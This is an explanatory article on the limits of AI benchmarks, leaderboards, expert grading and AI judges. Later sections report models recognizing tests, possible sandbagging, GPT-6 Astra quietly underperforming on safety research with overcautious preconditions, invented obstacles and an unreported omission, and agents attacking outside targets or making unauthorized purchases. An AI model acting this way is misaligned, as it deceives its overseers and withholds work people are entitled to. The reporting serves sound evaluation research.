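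The last column matters most to a lay reader. The graders were other consultants and business students who didn't know the right answer and scored only how coherent each recommendation was. Among the consultants who got the brand wrong, those without GPT-4 averaged 5.3, and those with it scored about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher. So a wrong recommendation written with GPT-4 scored around 7, while a correct one written without it averaged 6. The estimate is rough because only about 20 consultants without AI got the answer wrong. Still, a client who chose the better-argued memo would often have chosen the wrong brand.

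### What a popular vote measures

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is the website whose votes supplied one of the rewards in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Anyone can type in a question, get answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. The site uses millions of these votes to rank the models, and newspapers and AI companies widely quote the ranking.

The votes measure which answer people prefer on questions they chose themselves. Preference is the right standard for a birthday poem but a weak one for a question about a drug dose, because a voter who knew the right dose would have had little reason to ask. Wen and colleagues add that the voters are anonymous and untrained, and often spend only about a minute on a comparison.

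*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) criticized the ranking on other grounds, using data on about 2 million comparisons. Some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data, while the developers of 83 models with downloadable weights together received less than a third. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

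Arena says that picking the best of several versions of a model raises its score by about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the gain shrinks as new votes come in. It also says that a simulation showing gains of more than 100 points used arbitrary numbers. A rough calculation for 27 versions favors Arena's position. In two tests of the same model that Arena cites, the margin of error was between 18 and 27 points. If all 27 versions were equally good, the luckiest would score about two standard errors too high, or 18 to 28 points. A model with a 28-point lead should win only about 54% of comparisons.

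The calculation assumes that the versions differ only by luck. If voters prefer some of them, the company will publish the version that voters like best, and fresh votes won't remove that advantage. According to The Decoder, Arena considers this good because it helps models suit millions of people. That is a reasonable defense of a popularity ranking, but it gives a patient or a litigant no reason to rely on one.

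Singh and colleagues also trained a model on increasing amounts of Arena data, and its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that the test has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to please that judge, but not how much the same training would please people. Arena's April 2026 rules still let companies test several unreleased versions, but Arena now marks a score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release.

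### Beliefs about what models can do

The second failure is harder to study because researchers have to compare people's beliefs with model abilities that change every few months. Most of the evidence is indirect, and it is mixed.

Schneiders and colleagues cite a study of 1,183 people who preferred a human doctor to a doctor with AI help, and both to an AI alone. But in their own experiments and one by Shekar and colleagues, people who didn't know the source rated the models' answers at least as highly as the professionals'. It seems that people discount an answer when they know a machine wrote it and trust it too readily when they don't, largely regardless of whether it is right.

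Another survey they cite found that 45% of people would probably ask a language model for legal advice in the future. The share was 58% for tenancy law and 25% for civil disputes. People clearly think models are more useful for some legal problems than others, but the survey didn't test whether models were better at tenancy law.

People's experience of the models depends on which one they used and how. On ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar puzzle games, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored 98.2% and 54.9%. These figures come from Zvi's collection of test results and reactions, which also includes a mathematics user who found Astra "basically unusable" because it refused requests, until an update fixed the problem. Someone who gave up on Astra in the first week would now have a false idea of it.

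Free versions also lead people to misjudge the models. Someone who came across invented legal citations from a free ChatGPT model would be right to distrust that model, but would have learned little about the best models available at the time.

Users' opinions can also differ sharply from test scores. According to Zvi, most feedback on Astra was negative even though it did extremely well on many hard tests. At Every, a media company with 30 staff who try new models on their writing, design and coding, nobody loved it. Another user reported that it had finished a mathematics project after two months of work with Claude Opus 5.5. Both reactions may be accurate because the users needed different things, and a reader who sees only one will be misled.

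People overestimate models in much the same way. An OpenAI researcher advertised Astra, at $20 a month, as a model that "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains." A buyer who overlooks "in some domains" might use it to review a contract, although it did poorly on the legal benchmark LAB-AA. Conversely, a person who still expects models to invent facts may not ask one for a useful second opinion.

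### Trying a model on something you know

People who want to judge a model for themselves are often advised to test it on a subject they know well. This is good advice as far as it goes, because they can spot errors that people unfamiliar with the subject would miss.

One Useful Thing gives an example. Its author, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed by Fable 5.2's business plan if a team of MBA students had produced it at the end of a semester, but he noticed that it assumed infrastructure that didn't exist yet. He also had the model rebuild a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major factual errors, but the first version was dull, and its explanations of the poems' rhythm and wording didn't take into account what Auden had said about them. Fable corrected each problem within minutes, but only after he pointed it out.

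A test like this is a poor guide to other subjects, though. The consultants at Boston Consulting Group couldn't safely rely on their experience with one consulting problem when they worked on the next. The uneven GDPx results across fields suggest that model performance varies at least as much between professions.

People also ask better questions about their own subject. A tax lawyer who tests a model on tax will mention the purchase date and use the correct terms without thinking about it. The same lawyer with a strange rash may leave out the symptom that matters, as many members of the public did when they asked models about medical scenarios. The tax test then makes the model look more useful than it will be on other subjects. It can also make the model look less useful, because experts enjoy asking trick questions that a client would never ask.

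Few people will check enough answers to learn how often a model is wrong. If a model answers ten questions correctly, its true error rate on such questions could still be as high as 26%. It would take about 300 correct answers in a row to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1%. Even experts can draw the wrong conclusion from long experience, like the developers who felt faster with AI while it slowed them down.

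Two people from different fields could learn more about a model by judging its answers to each other's questions. A nurse could write the legal questions she would ask, in her own words, and a lawyer could judge the answers. The lawyer could ask medical questions in the same way, and the nurse could judge those answers. Each would see how the model handles a layperson's wording, and an expert would know whether the answer was right.

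## Why do developers struggle to measure their own models?

Developers sometimes have to correct scores they have published, or discover faults in daily use that their tests missed, even though they can hire hundreds of nurses and lawyers, run a test thousands of times and read the model's reasoning. Both the tests and the models contribute to these problems.

### Borrowed expertise

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 weeks in the summer of 2025 with a team at a private US university that was building a chatbot to advise faculty on teaching. The three developers knew a lot about AI but weren't teaching consultants, so they wanted recordings of the university's own consultants at work to learn what good advice looks like. The team dropped the idea because faculty members sometimes confide problems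 that could harm their careers, and a recorder might have discouraged them. It then staged a few consultations, but these produced too little material, and the transcripts took too long to clean up. In the end, the developers built a program that played an instructor with a problem, and paid 18 experts by the hour to reply to it in writing.

This produced more than 130 conversations, but the experts found the work repetitive. One could manage only two or three at a time, and remarked on handing over "all my tips and tricks" to a system that might take the job. The experts said they would have been less comfortable doing this for a company. Commercial developers can pay experts more, but they can't count on the goodwill of colleagues.

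The team also needed criteria for scoring the chatbot. The project manager rated the developers' own list at about six out of ten and thought experts could bring it to nine. Experts revised the list in three 90-minute workshops, but some kept forgetting that they were supposed to judge the criteria, not the chatbot. They also couldn't see how a change in wording affected the automatic scores, so they made only small edits.

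The experts then tried to grade the chatbot's answers but found it so tedious that the developers took over, reasoning that they had learned how the experts judge. The developers also adjusted an AI judge's instructions until its rankings came closer to the experts' and their own. The final scores therefore relied heavily on people who had called themselves non-experts. The developers paid less attention to criteria on which nearly every answer got a perfect score, because these couldn't separate one model from another. That makes sense for comparing models, but a criterion that every model meets today may still matter most to users.

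That team was small and had little money, and large developers can do better. OpenAI had 262 physicians write the criteria for HealthBench, and GDPval turned away more than nine in ten applicants. But spending more doesn't ensure that experts agree, and GDPval's carefully chosen graders often disagreed.

### Wrong answer keys

Questions with a single correct answer avoid much of this disagreement, if the answer key is correct. In 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for science, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields. It estimated that about 29% of the official answers to these questions conflicted with published research.

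Wrong answer keys become more common in such tests because of how the questions are chosen. The exam's makers kept questions that leading models got wrong. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 have a wrong answer key, and models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 bad ones, so the share of bad questions rises from 5% to about 21%. If models correctly answered 95% of the sound questions, about half of the remaining questions would be bad.

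Epoch AI had expert mathematicians write and review the problems in FrontierMath, which typically take a specialist several hours to solve. After second reviews of a random sample, Epoch AI estimated that about 1 problem in 20 needed correcting. Its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* used 10% as a cautious estimate of the error rate. On June 12, 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) announced an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The changelog of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, out of what must have been 350.

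The corrections raised scores across the board and left the ranking of models broadly the same, as backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* notes. Simple arithmetic explains why. If a share *w* of the keys is wrong, a model with true accuracy *a* that never happens to match a wrong key scores

measured score = (1 − *w*) × *a*

If 29% of the answer keys are wrong, a model that is actually right 90% of the time scores 64%, and one that is right 60% of the time scores 43%. The ranking stays the same, but both scores are too low, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 21 because the better model loses more points. Some of the errors in FrontierMath may not have made the key wrong, so the effect there was probably smaller than the same calculation would give with 42% wrong keys.

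An automatic grader can distort a score more than errors in the answer key do. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) re-examined GPT-5.6 Sol's results on 100 questions from PHYBench, a physics test. After up to five attempts, the grader still rejected the model's answers to 56 questions. Of these, 13 had an error in the question or key, 40 were graded incorrectly, and only three were the model's own mistakes. A grader can make such errors when a correct answer takes a different form from the one in the key. Removing the faulty questions and correcting the grading raised the model's average score over four attempts from 26.5% to 90.2%. The original score was low partly because the researchers gave no credit for near matches, whereas PHYBench also reports a score with partial credit.

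Chandra and colleagues' *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics with solutions by experts. Some of those solutions were wrong, so several of GPT-6 Astra's correct answers were first counted as errors. After these were corrected, the model's score was 49 of 50.

All four of these corrections favored the models, but they may give a one-sided picture. People recheck the key when a strong model disagrees with it, but they don't have the same reason to recheck when the model and the key agree on a wrong answer, or when a lenient test passes a bad one. Lenient tests do pass bad answers, since maintainers rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed automatic tests.

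### Tests that don't measure what their names suggest

A test has *construct validity* if its score is good evidence about the ability it is meant to measure. A written exam on traffic rules has high construct validity as a test of whether someone knows the rules, but much lower validity as a test of whether they can drive. An employer who relies on the exam to hire a delivery driver may misjudge the person's driving even if the exam is graded perfectly.

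Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. They broke each benchmark into the ability it was meant to measure, the task used to test that ability, and the scoring rule. GSM8K, for example, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. It uses school word problems and counts an answer only if it exactly matches the key. A benchmark can go wrong in any of these parts. For example, if it borrows problems from an exam without calculators, most of the numbers will be easy to work with, so it won't predict how a model handles harder ones.

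Of the 445 papers, 78% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% used complete real-life tasks, about a third compared models with people, and only 16% used error margins or statistical tests to compare results. About 53% offered some evidence that their benchmark measured what they claimed it did.

When two experts classified the same 46 papers for the review, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement, so the review's percentages are approximate. The papers also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer benchmarks such as GDPval use much more realistic tasks.

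Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested the validity of benchmarks by running 53 models on 56 of them and comparing the rankings. If two benchmarks both measure bias, a model that does well on one should usually do well on the other, and their rankings should resemble each other more than they resemble rankings from reasoning benchmarks.

A well-known bias test called BBQ failed this check, because its accuracy scores ranked models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to know. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, and nobody can tell which from the score. BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies publish with a new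 model, so a developer may report progress on bias when the model has only become better at reasoning.

Tests that used an AI judge also tended to rank models alike, and a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did. Desai and colleagues caution that general ability may drive performance on many tests at once, which would make tests of different skills rank models alike even if each test is sound. But that doesn't explain the effect of the scoring format.

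### Leaked and worn-out tests

A model may have been trained on a test's questions, in which case its score partly reflects memory. This is more likely when a test reuses old material, as 38% of the benchmarks in the review did. Only the developer can search its own training data, but even developers lose track of what is in it. In November 2025, Anthropic corrected the system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4.5. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the company had trained on the public test puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning, as well as the public training puzzles it had originally reported.

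The original card included a chart of public test set scores, which training could have inflated. Anthropic replaced it with scores on puzzles that the test's organizers hold back and that Anthropic had not used for training. The correction worked because outside organizers controlled those puzzles.

FrontierMath's problems aren't public, but OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI can see these problems and their solutions, except for 50 that Epoch holds back. This access doesn't mean that OpenAI trains on them. The hidden problems allow a check, since a model that had learned the visible ones would do worse on the hidden ones. But the check is weak because, with 250 visible problems, 50 hidden ones and a score near 50%, a gap of less than about 15 points could be chance.

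Developers can keep tests from leaking into training data by writing new ones after training, as OpenAI did for some of its safety tests of GPT-6 Astra. But new tests soon become too easy to be informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives scores on four versions of HealthBench.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
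| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

The first row is a typical case of *saturation*, because every model scores near the top and the test can't separate them. The second row is a less obvious case. OpenAI believes that even at a score of 58, the best models are close to the test's "noise ceiling", where most of the remaining lost points presumably come from inconsistent grading and disputable criteria. Someone who looked only at that row would conclude that OpenAI's models had hardly improved at medicine between April and September, although they gained 13 points on HealthBench Professional.

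Safety tests also become less useful once models score near the maximum. OpenAI retired two tests of whether instructions hidden in web pages or files can hijack a model, because recent models had saturated them.

### Prompts, tools and settings

A score also depends on *elicitation*, the effort put into getting the best out of a model. When OpenAI announced o3-mini in early 2025, its scores on FrontierMath included one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. A contributor from Epoch AI to the discussion *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reported that Epoch's own run had given 11%. The contributor could only guess that OpenAI might have reached the higher figure with tools, a better scaffold, far more computing time or a vote among many answers. The public had no way to get such results. Both scores may be honest, but the lower one is a fairer guide for customers, while the higher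 one is more useful for judging what the model could do for someone determined to get the most out of it.

Instructions can change safety results just as much. OpenAI placed its models in simulated offices with email, sales and project software, and made the tasks deliberately tricky, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Without special instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases. When it received the rules that tell a deployed agent when to ask for approval, the rate fell to 8.0%. The same rules hardly affected GPT-6 Astra, whose rate went from 3.4% to 3.0%. Sol therefore looks about five and a half times as risky as Astra without the rules, but less than three times as risky with them.

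Desai and colleagues had a similar problem when they compared their rankings with those in HELM, an older collection of benchmark results. HELM shows a model a few worked examples before each question, while they showed none. On ten benchmarks the two sets of rankings had an average correlation of 0.74, but the correlation was only 0.25 on four that require a freely written answer to match the key exactly. Under that rule, a model that knows the answer but writes it in the wrong format scores the same as one that doesn't know it. The comparison covers only three models, so the numbers are rough.

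Developers sometimes run tests incorrectly. Nineteen days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the evaluation. Outsiders would have had trouble finding the error because they can't see the settings of an internal run.

### Models that recognize a test

Models may behave better when they recognize that they are being tested. This recognition is called *evaluation awareness*, and researchers detect it mostly by reading a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it answers.

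In October 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 4.5 in scenarios where it could commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. Anthropic chose not to publish the full results because the model often wrote that it was being tested, and the company didn't trust its behavior to be representative (system card, quoted in Willison, 2025).

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. At a high reasoning setting, the model voiced awareness that it was being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, the rate was 50.6%. Apollo saw little misbehavior but concluded that this was not substantial evidence either way, because the model showed so much awareness and Apollo had so little time. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported even more signs of awareness for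 GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

A model that suspects it is being tested may distort the results by behaving better than usual, or by acting recklessly because it thinks nothing is real. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment. When the instructions didn't specify whether the internet was off limits, the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts. An explicit ban reduced this to 2 of 500. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and the institute can't yet tell how much that influenced its actions.

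One possible remedy is to leave out every case in which the model mentions a test. OpenAI did this in a comparison based on its employees' real programming tasks, and Astra's advantage over its predecessor stayed about the same (57% fewer serious violations, compared with 53% before the exclusion). This suggests that the advantage didn't depend on awareness the models put into words, but the method can't exclude cases in which a model recognizes a test without mentioning it.

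*Sandbagging*, when a model deliberately does poorly on a test, would be hardest to detect in tests of dangerous abilities. On OpenAI's own biology tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than the previous model in one group and slightly better in another, while tests by an outside organization, Sequitur Research, showed large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model noticed it was being tested and didn't do its best. The two sets of tests may also just have measured different things, and we can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

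So far, most of the evidence on evaluation awareness comes from tests of safety and honesty. Researchers don't yet know whether a model drafts a better contract for a benchmark than for a client.

### Weaker work without a warning

A model can also put less effort into some subjects than others without disclosing it. OpenAI published a clear case on November 4, 2026. Its researchers had noticed that GPT-6 Astra got stuck on safety research, where it added unnecessary preconditions, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

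To test the suspicion, OpenAI made pairs of programming tasks that used the same code but had different names, comments and documentation, so that one looked like research on making AI safe and the other like research on making it more capable. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes the test. After OpenAI excluded certain attempts, Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden rubric when the task looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference.

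| Attempts included | Gap in rubric items completed |
|---|---|
| All | 6 points |
| No open refusals | 5 points |
| Also no attempts in which the model's reasoning revealed a decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also no attempts in which the reasoning showed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

The last step almost closes the gap, which suggests that ethical doubt has something to do with the weaker work. But the excluded attempts might have involved harder or more delicate tasks, so the table can't prove that doubt was the cause. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was trying to hide its abilities or obstruct safety research as part of a plan. Its simplest explanation is that the model was too cautious, and the gap grew by half when the instructions told the model to be careful.

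In principle, a model with doubts about a task should refuse openly. But when one researcher asked Astra to export data that included a grading model's reasoning, Astra left the reasoning out and decided not to mention this in its summary. Among employees' everyday requests, Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to hold back without telling the user in 0.25% of safety tasks and 0.11% of capabilities tasks. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi stresses that these figures are probably too low, because most of the underperformance in the experiment came without such a statement.

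OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly didn't flag the behavior. The company first noticed the problem on August 20, two weeks before it released Astra. The system card released with the model included tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had looked for sabotage of safety research and found none. A model that quietly does less can look like one that has difficulty with the task, and a test for sabotage may not detect it.

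Training may have made the problem worse. The gap was close to zero early in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model is rewarded for good results, and grew to 6 points by the end. In some tests, one of the automatic graders used in that stage scored quiet underperformance higher than either open refusal or full help. OpenAI hasn't established that this grader caused the increase.

Developers increasingly use models to build and run their tests. If a model does worse work than it could when writing a test of monitoring systems, the developer may conclude that monitors are harder to evade than they are.

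### What developers know better than anyone

Developers also have information that outsiders cannot match. For the Astra card, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents. It kept each conversation up to the last step, then had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each take that step, while a language model imitated the tools' responses. A monitor looked for serious violations, such as deleting data without permission, and found 34 for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When a judge had to pick the real record from pairs of a real record and an Astra replay, it picked the replay 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

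Astra's 34 violations amount to about 1 in 1,600 tasks, so an outside researcher with 500 similar tasks would see none about three quarters of the time. The result applies mainly to programming inside an AI company, and OpenAI warns against treating it as a direct measure of safety elsewhere.

OpenAI also collects conversations in which ChatGPT users reported a factual error, and checks whether a new model repeats it. These are real questions and real mistakes, which a benchmark designer would have to imagine. But users report only the errors they notice, so someone like Anna, the condo owner whose tax advice left out a deadline, would not have flagged the answer she got.

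Using a model internally can reveal problems that no test designer thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff trying out a model built for very long tasks saw new kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and restored limited access after further training and monitoring. The Astra case was also discovered because several researchers complained about their daily work.

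Developers can also take measurements during training. Only OpenAI could measure how the gap on safety research grew from one stage of training to the next. It also has private tests to check which public benchmarks are informative, and found that gains on HealthBench Professional predicted gains on those tests much better than gains on older versions did. Apollo, by contrast, had to compare Astra with GPT-5.5 because it couldn't read GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought.

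Even developers usually can't see what happens after a conversation about professional work ends. OpenAI can count how many people ask about selling a home, how long they stay and whether they complain, but it doesn't see their tax returns. A hospital knows which patients came back and a law firm knows which contracts ended in a dispute, but neither can see how the model behaves with everyone else. Measuring the harm from wrong answers would take records of both the conversations and their outcomes, as in the Kenyan clinics, where researchers could follow the patients for 14 days.

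## Can the grading be done without experts?

Expert grading costs too much to repeat for every new model. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), a paper on checking automated graders, puts the price of an oncologist's time at up to $500 an hour. At that rate, the 1,980 verdicts that GDPval's researchers collected for each model, at about an hour each, would cost nearly $1 million. Most test designers therefore use a cheaper grader, usually another model, sometimes a layperson with a model's help, and for some kinds of work a program that checks the result.

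### How an AI judge works

An AI judge is a model that grades another model's work. The tester gives it the task, the answer and usually a rubric, and asks for a verdict, such as whether the answer meets a criterion. It can also pick the better of two answers, but their order can affect its choice. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI coach for dental hygiene, avoided this problem by scoring each answer in a separate prompt.

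To validate a judge, testers have experts grade a sample of the same answers and count how often the verdicts match. This raw agreement can overstate how good the judge is. If experts accept 90% of the answers, a judge that accepts everything agrees with them 90% of the time without telling good from bad. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is zero for such a judge. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 models as judges and found that raw agreement was 33 to 41 points higher than the chance-corrected figure for every one. A judge can also be consistent but inaccurate. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of a human panel.

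It also matters which way a judge errs. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) compared several judges with the majority verdict of experts. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.726, but the paper chose GPT-5.4, with 0.715. Gemini wrongly rejected about three items for every one it wrongly accepted, while GPT-5.4's errors were nearly balanced. Under full-pass scoring, a judge that errs mostly toward rejection fails many good answers.

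### GDPval's automated grader

OpenAI's GPT-5-based grader for GDPval compares a model's deliverable with the professional's, as the human graders do. It agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. The gap in accuracy is probably wider than the 5-point gap in agreement that Patwardhan and colleagues report. By the earlier calculation, experts who agree with each other 70.8% of the time each pick the better deliverable about 82% of the time. If the grader makes its mistakes independently of theirs, it must be right about 74% of the time, which is about 8 points lower.

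The researchers also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't handle them reliably. It has no internet access, can run only Python, and struggles with sounds other than speech. The grader agreed less with experts about the work of strong OpenAI models, possibly because models tend to rate their own output higher.

The grader and the experts agreed most on weak models' work, which is the easiest to tell from a professional's, and so did the experts among themselves. A developer who validates a grader on last year's models may therefore overestimate how well it will grade next year's.

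### A judge that met better models

The Remote Labor Index shows how large this effect can be. To save money, the Center for AI Safety built an agent to act as the judge. It opens the worker agent's and the freelancer's files in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the worker agent's version. The researchers set the judge's acceptance threshold so that, for four earlier agents, it accepted about as many projects as people had. They then ran it on two newer models.

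| Agents | Projects accepted by people | Projects accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier agents, used to set the threshold | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Of GPT-5.5's 240 projects, the judge accepted about 43 and people accepted 15. Even if the 43 included all 15, a client would have turned down the other 28, so the judge accepted at least 12% of GPT-5.5's bad deliverables. For the earlier agents, that share can't have been much above 3%, because the judge accepted only about 3% of everything they produced.

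The most likely reason is that stronger models' failures are harder to see. To catch GPT-5.5's misleading bathroom picture, for example, a judge has to open the 3D project and inspect the geometry, which requires the kind of computer use that today's agents are worst at. So the judge shares the weaknesses of the agents it grades. Its threshold also suited failures that the newer models had largely stopped making.

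The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did (a rank correlation of 0.90), which makes it useful for tracking relative progress. But it understated the differences between the top models. People accepted a third more projects from Opus 4.8 than from GPT-5.5, while the judge accepted only 5% more.

The human verdicts aren't easy to validate either. Scale Labs, which runs the human grading, reports that graders agree 94.4% of the time. But two graders who each accepted a random 3% of the deliverables would also agree about 94% of the time. When successes are this rare, high agreement doesn't show that the graders recognize them.

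Legal grading has a similar problem. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German law, tested whether GPT-5.4-mini could replace a human reviewer. The model's average score was almost identical to that of human reviewers. Measured against an expert's grades, it passed the replacement test on solutions written by people (0.60) but failed on those written by models (0.00). The researchers had few reviewers and treat this result as tentative, but the failure matters because AI judges usually grade answers written by models.

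A newer judge may not help. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared 18 steps from one version or size of a judge to the next and found a clear improvement in only two, both from a very small model to a slightly larger one. Using several judges from different companies may not help much either, because a panel can't outvote a mistake that most of its members share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research on more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across companies.

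### Errors that the rubric doesn't mention

A judge using a rubric written by experts doesn't need to know the subject, as long as the rubric covers what the answer got wrong. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when it doesn't. They had one model answer questions from HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks, then had another insert a single error into each answer, such as a wrong dose or a dangerous drug combination, and leave the rest unchanged. The same judge scored both versions with the same rubric. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample of the errors, and in 80% of their reviews they said the error would change the diagnosis or the treatment.

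Often an error didn't change the score at all. In one example, an answer with a hundredfold overdose scored practically the same as the safe version. Rubrics worked best when they contained the specific fact at stake and worst on errors that nobody could have foreseen when writing them. In a separate experiment, another model wrote very specific rubrics with access to the correct information. When the criteria that checked facts were deleted, the share of hard cases in which the right and wrong answers tied rose from 3.6% to 39%.

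Rubrics are therefore good at finding omissions, because the expert has listed what belongs in the answer, but poor at finding false additions, because nobody can list everything a model might invent. LAB-AA's separate check for hallucinations is one way to catch these additions. Farrow and colleagues tried adding criteria for known types of error and looking up the facts in outside sources. Both methods caught some of the missed errors, but they also flagged answers with no planted errors.

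Judges can also notice an error and still give too much credit. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes cases in which a judge identified a student's key mistake but scored the solution too high, apparently because the approach was plausible or the final answer was right.

Having experts check the judge's verdicts saves them some time, but they miss some errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), which used AI to rate teaching videos, experts caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted in the ratings and objected to 10% of the correct ones. They didn't always act on the errors they recognized. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

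### Putting experts' reasoning into the judge

Goldfarb and colleagues, whose company sells this kind of evaluation, try to copy how experts reason as well as what they conclude. They show senior experts real AI answers and ask which details shaped their opinion and what would have changed it. They use these interviews to write detailed standards with examples. Other experts then use the standards to label a set of answers, and the company adjusts an AI judge until its labels match the experts'. The standards stay fixed at that stage, so nobody can redefine a good answer to suit the judge.

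Their paper tests the method on news, where one question is whether an AI answer cites good sources. It compares the method with two AI coding agents that got a short description of the task and some examples, wrote their own scoring rules and revised them once.

| Agreement with experts | Judge with expert standards | Claude Code alone | Codex alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of sources (correlation) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
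| Spotting bad sources (kappa) | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Sourcing of whole answers (correlation) | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average error on a 100-point scale | 12.8 | 28.9 | 27.6 |

The gain is large, but the comparison favored the method because the coding agents were not told what the experts counted as a bad source, such as one that was commercial, state-controlled or writing outside its area of competence. Giving the agents a page of definitions might have closed much of the gap, but Goldfarb and colleagues leave that test for later. Even with the standards, the judge's ratings of whole answers, which matter most to a reader, correlated only modestly with the experts' ratings.

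The method still needs experts. It took several hundred hours of interviews, and every new field needs its own experts and standards. The company has also not yet validated its check of factual accuracy, which a hospital or law firm would need most and which the company expects to be harder than judging sources.

Written standards can help even experts. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, worked with scientists who graded a model's answers about their own papers. In one case, the model developer noted that an answer about testing a set of microphones lacked detail, while the scientist saw that it had the order of the tests wrong. The team sorted such errors into 20 types. When ten other scientists used the list, it seemed to help them find invented details and wrong citations that they had overlooked.

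*Metric Match* makes a smaller saving by choosing which answers experts should label to check a judge. Several other models first grade all the answers, which is cheap. The method then draws 20 random samples and picks the one where the judge's rate of agreement with those models is closest to its rate on the whole set. Experts label only that sample. In tests on 15 sets of human ratings, this cut the error in estimating a judge's reliability by 18.7% on average, and it needed 32.5% fewer labels to match the accuracy of a random sample. For one medical dataset, it needed 25 labels instead of 50, which saves $1,041.67 if each label takes five minutes of an expert's time at $500 an hour.

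The method beat a random sample on average, but in only about 54% of individual trials. It also assumes that a sample typical of how well other models agree with the judge is typical of how well experts do, which is doubtful if the models share blind spots that experts don't have. Unell and colleagues also warn against confusing reliability with accuracy, since a judge can agree with its human raters and still be wrong whenever they are.

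### Laypeople with a model's help

*Sandwiching* is an experiment that tests whether non-experts can supervise a model with expertise they lack. In the version described in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026), a non-expert tries to get good work out of a model that is capable of it but may not deliver it, and an expert then grades the result without helping. The closer the result comes to what expert supervision would achieve, the better the supervision method. The name refers to the model's place between the non-expert and the expert.

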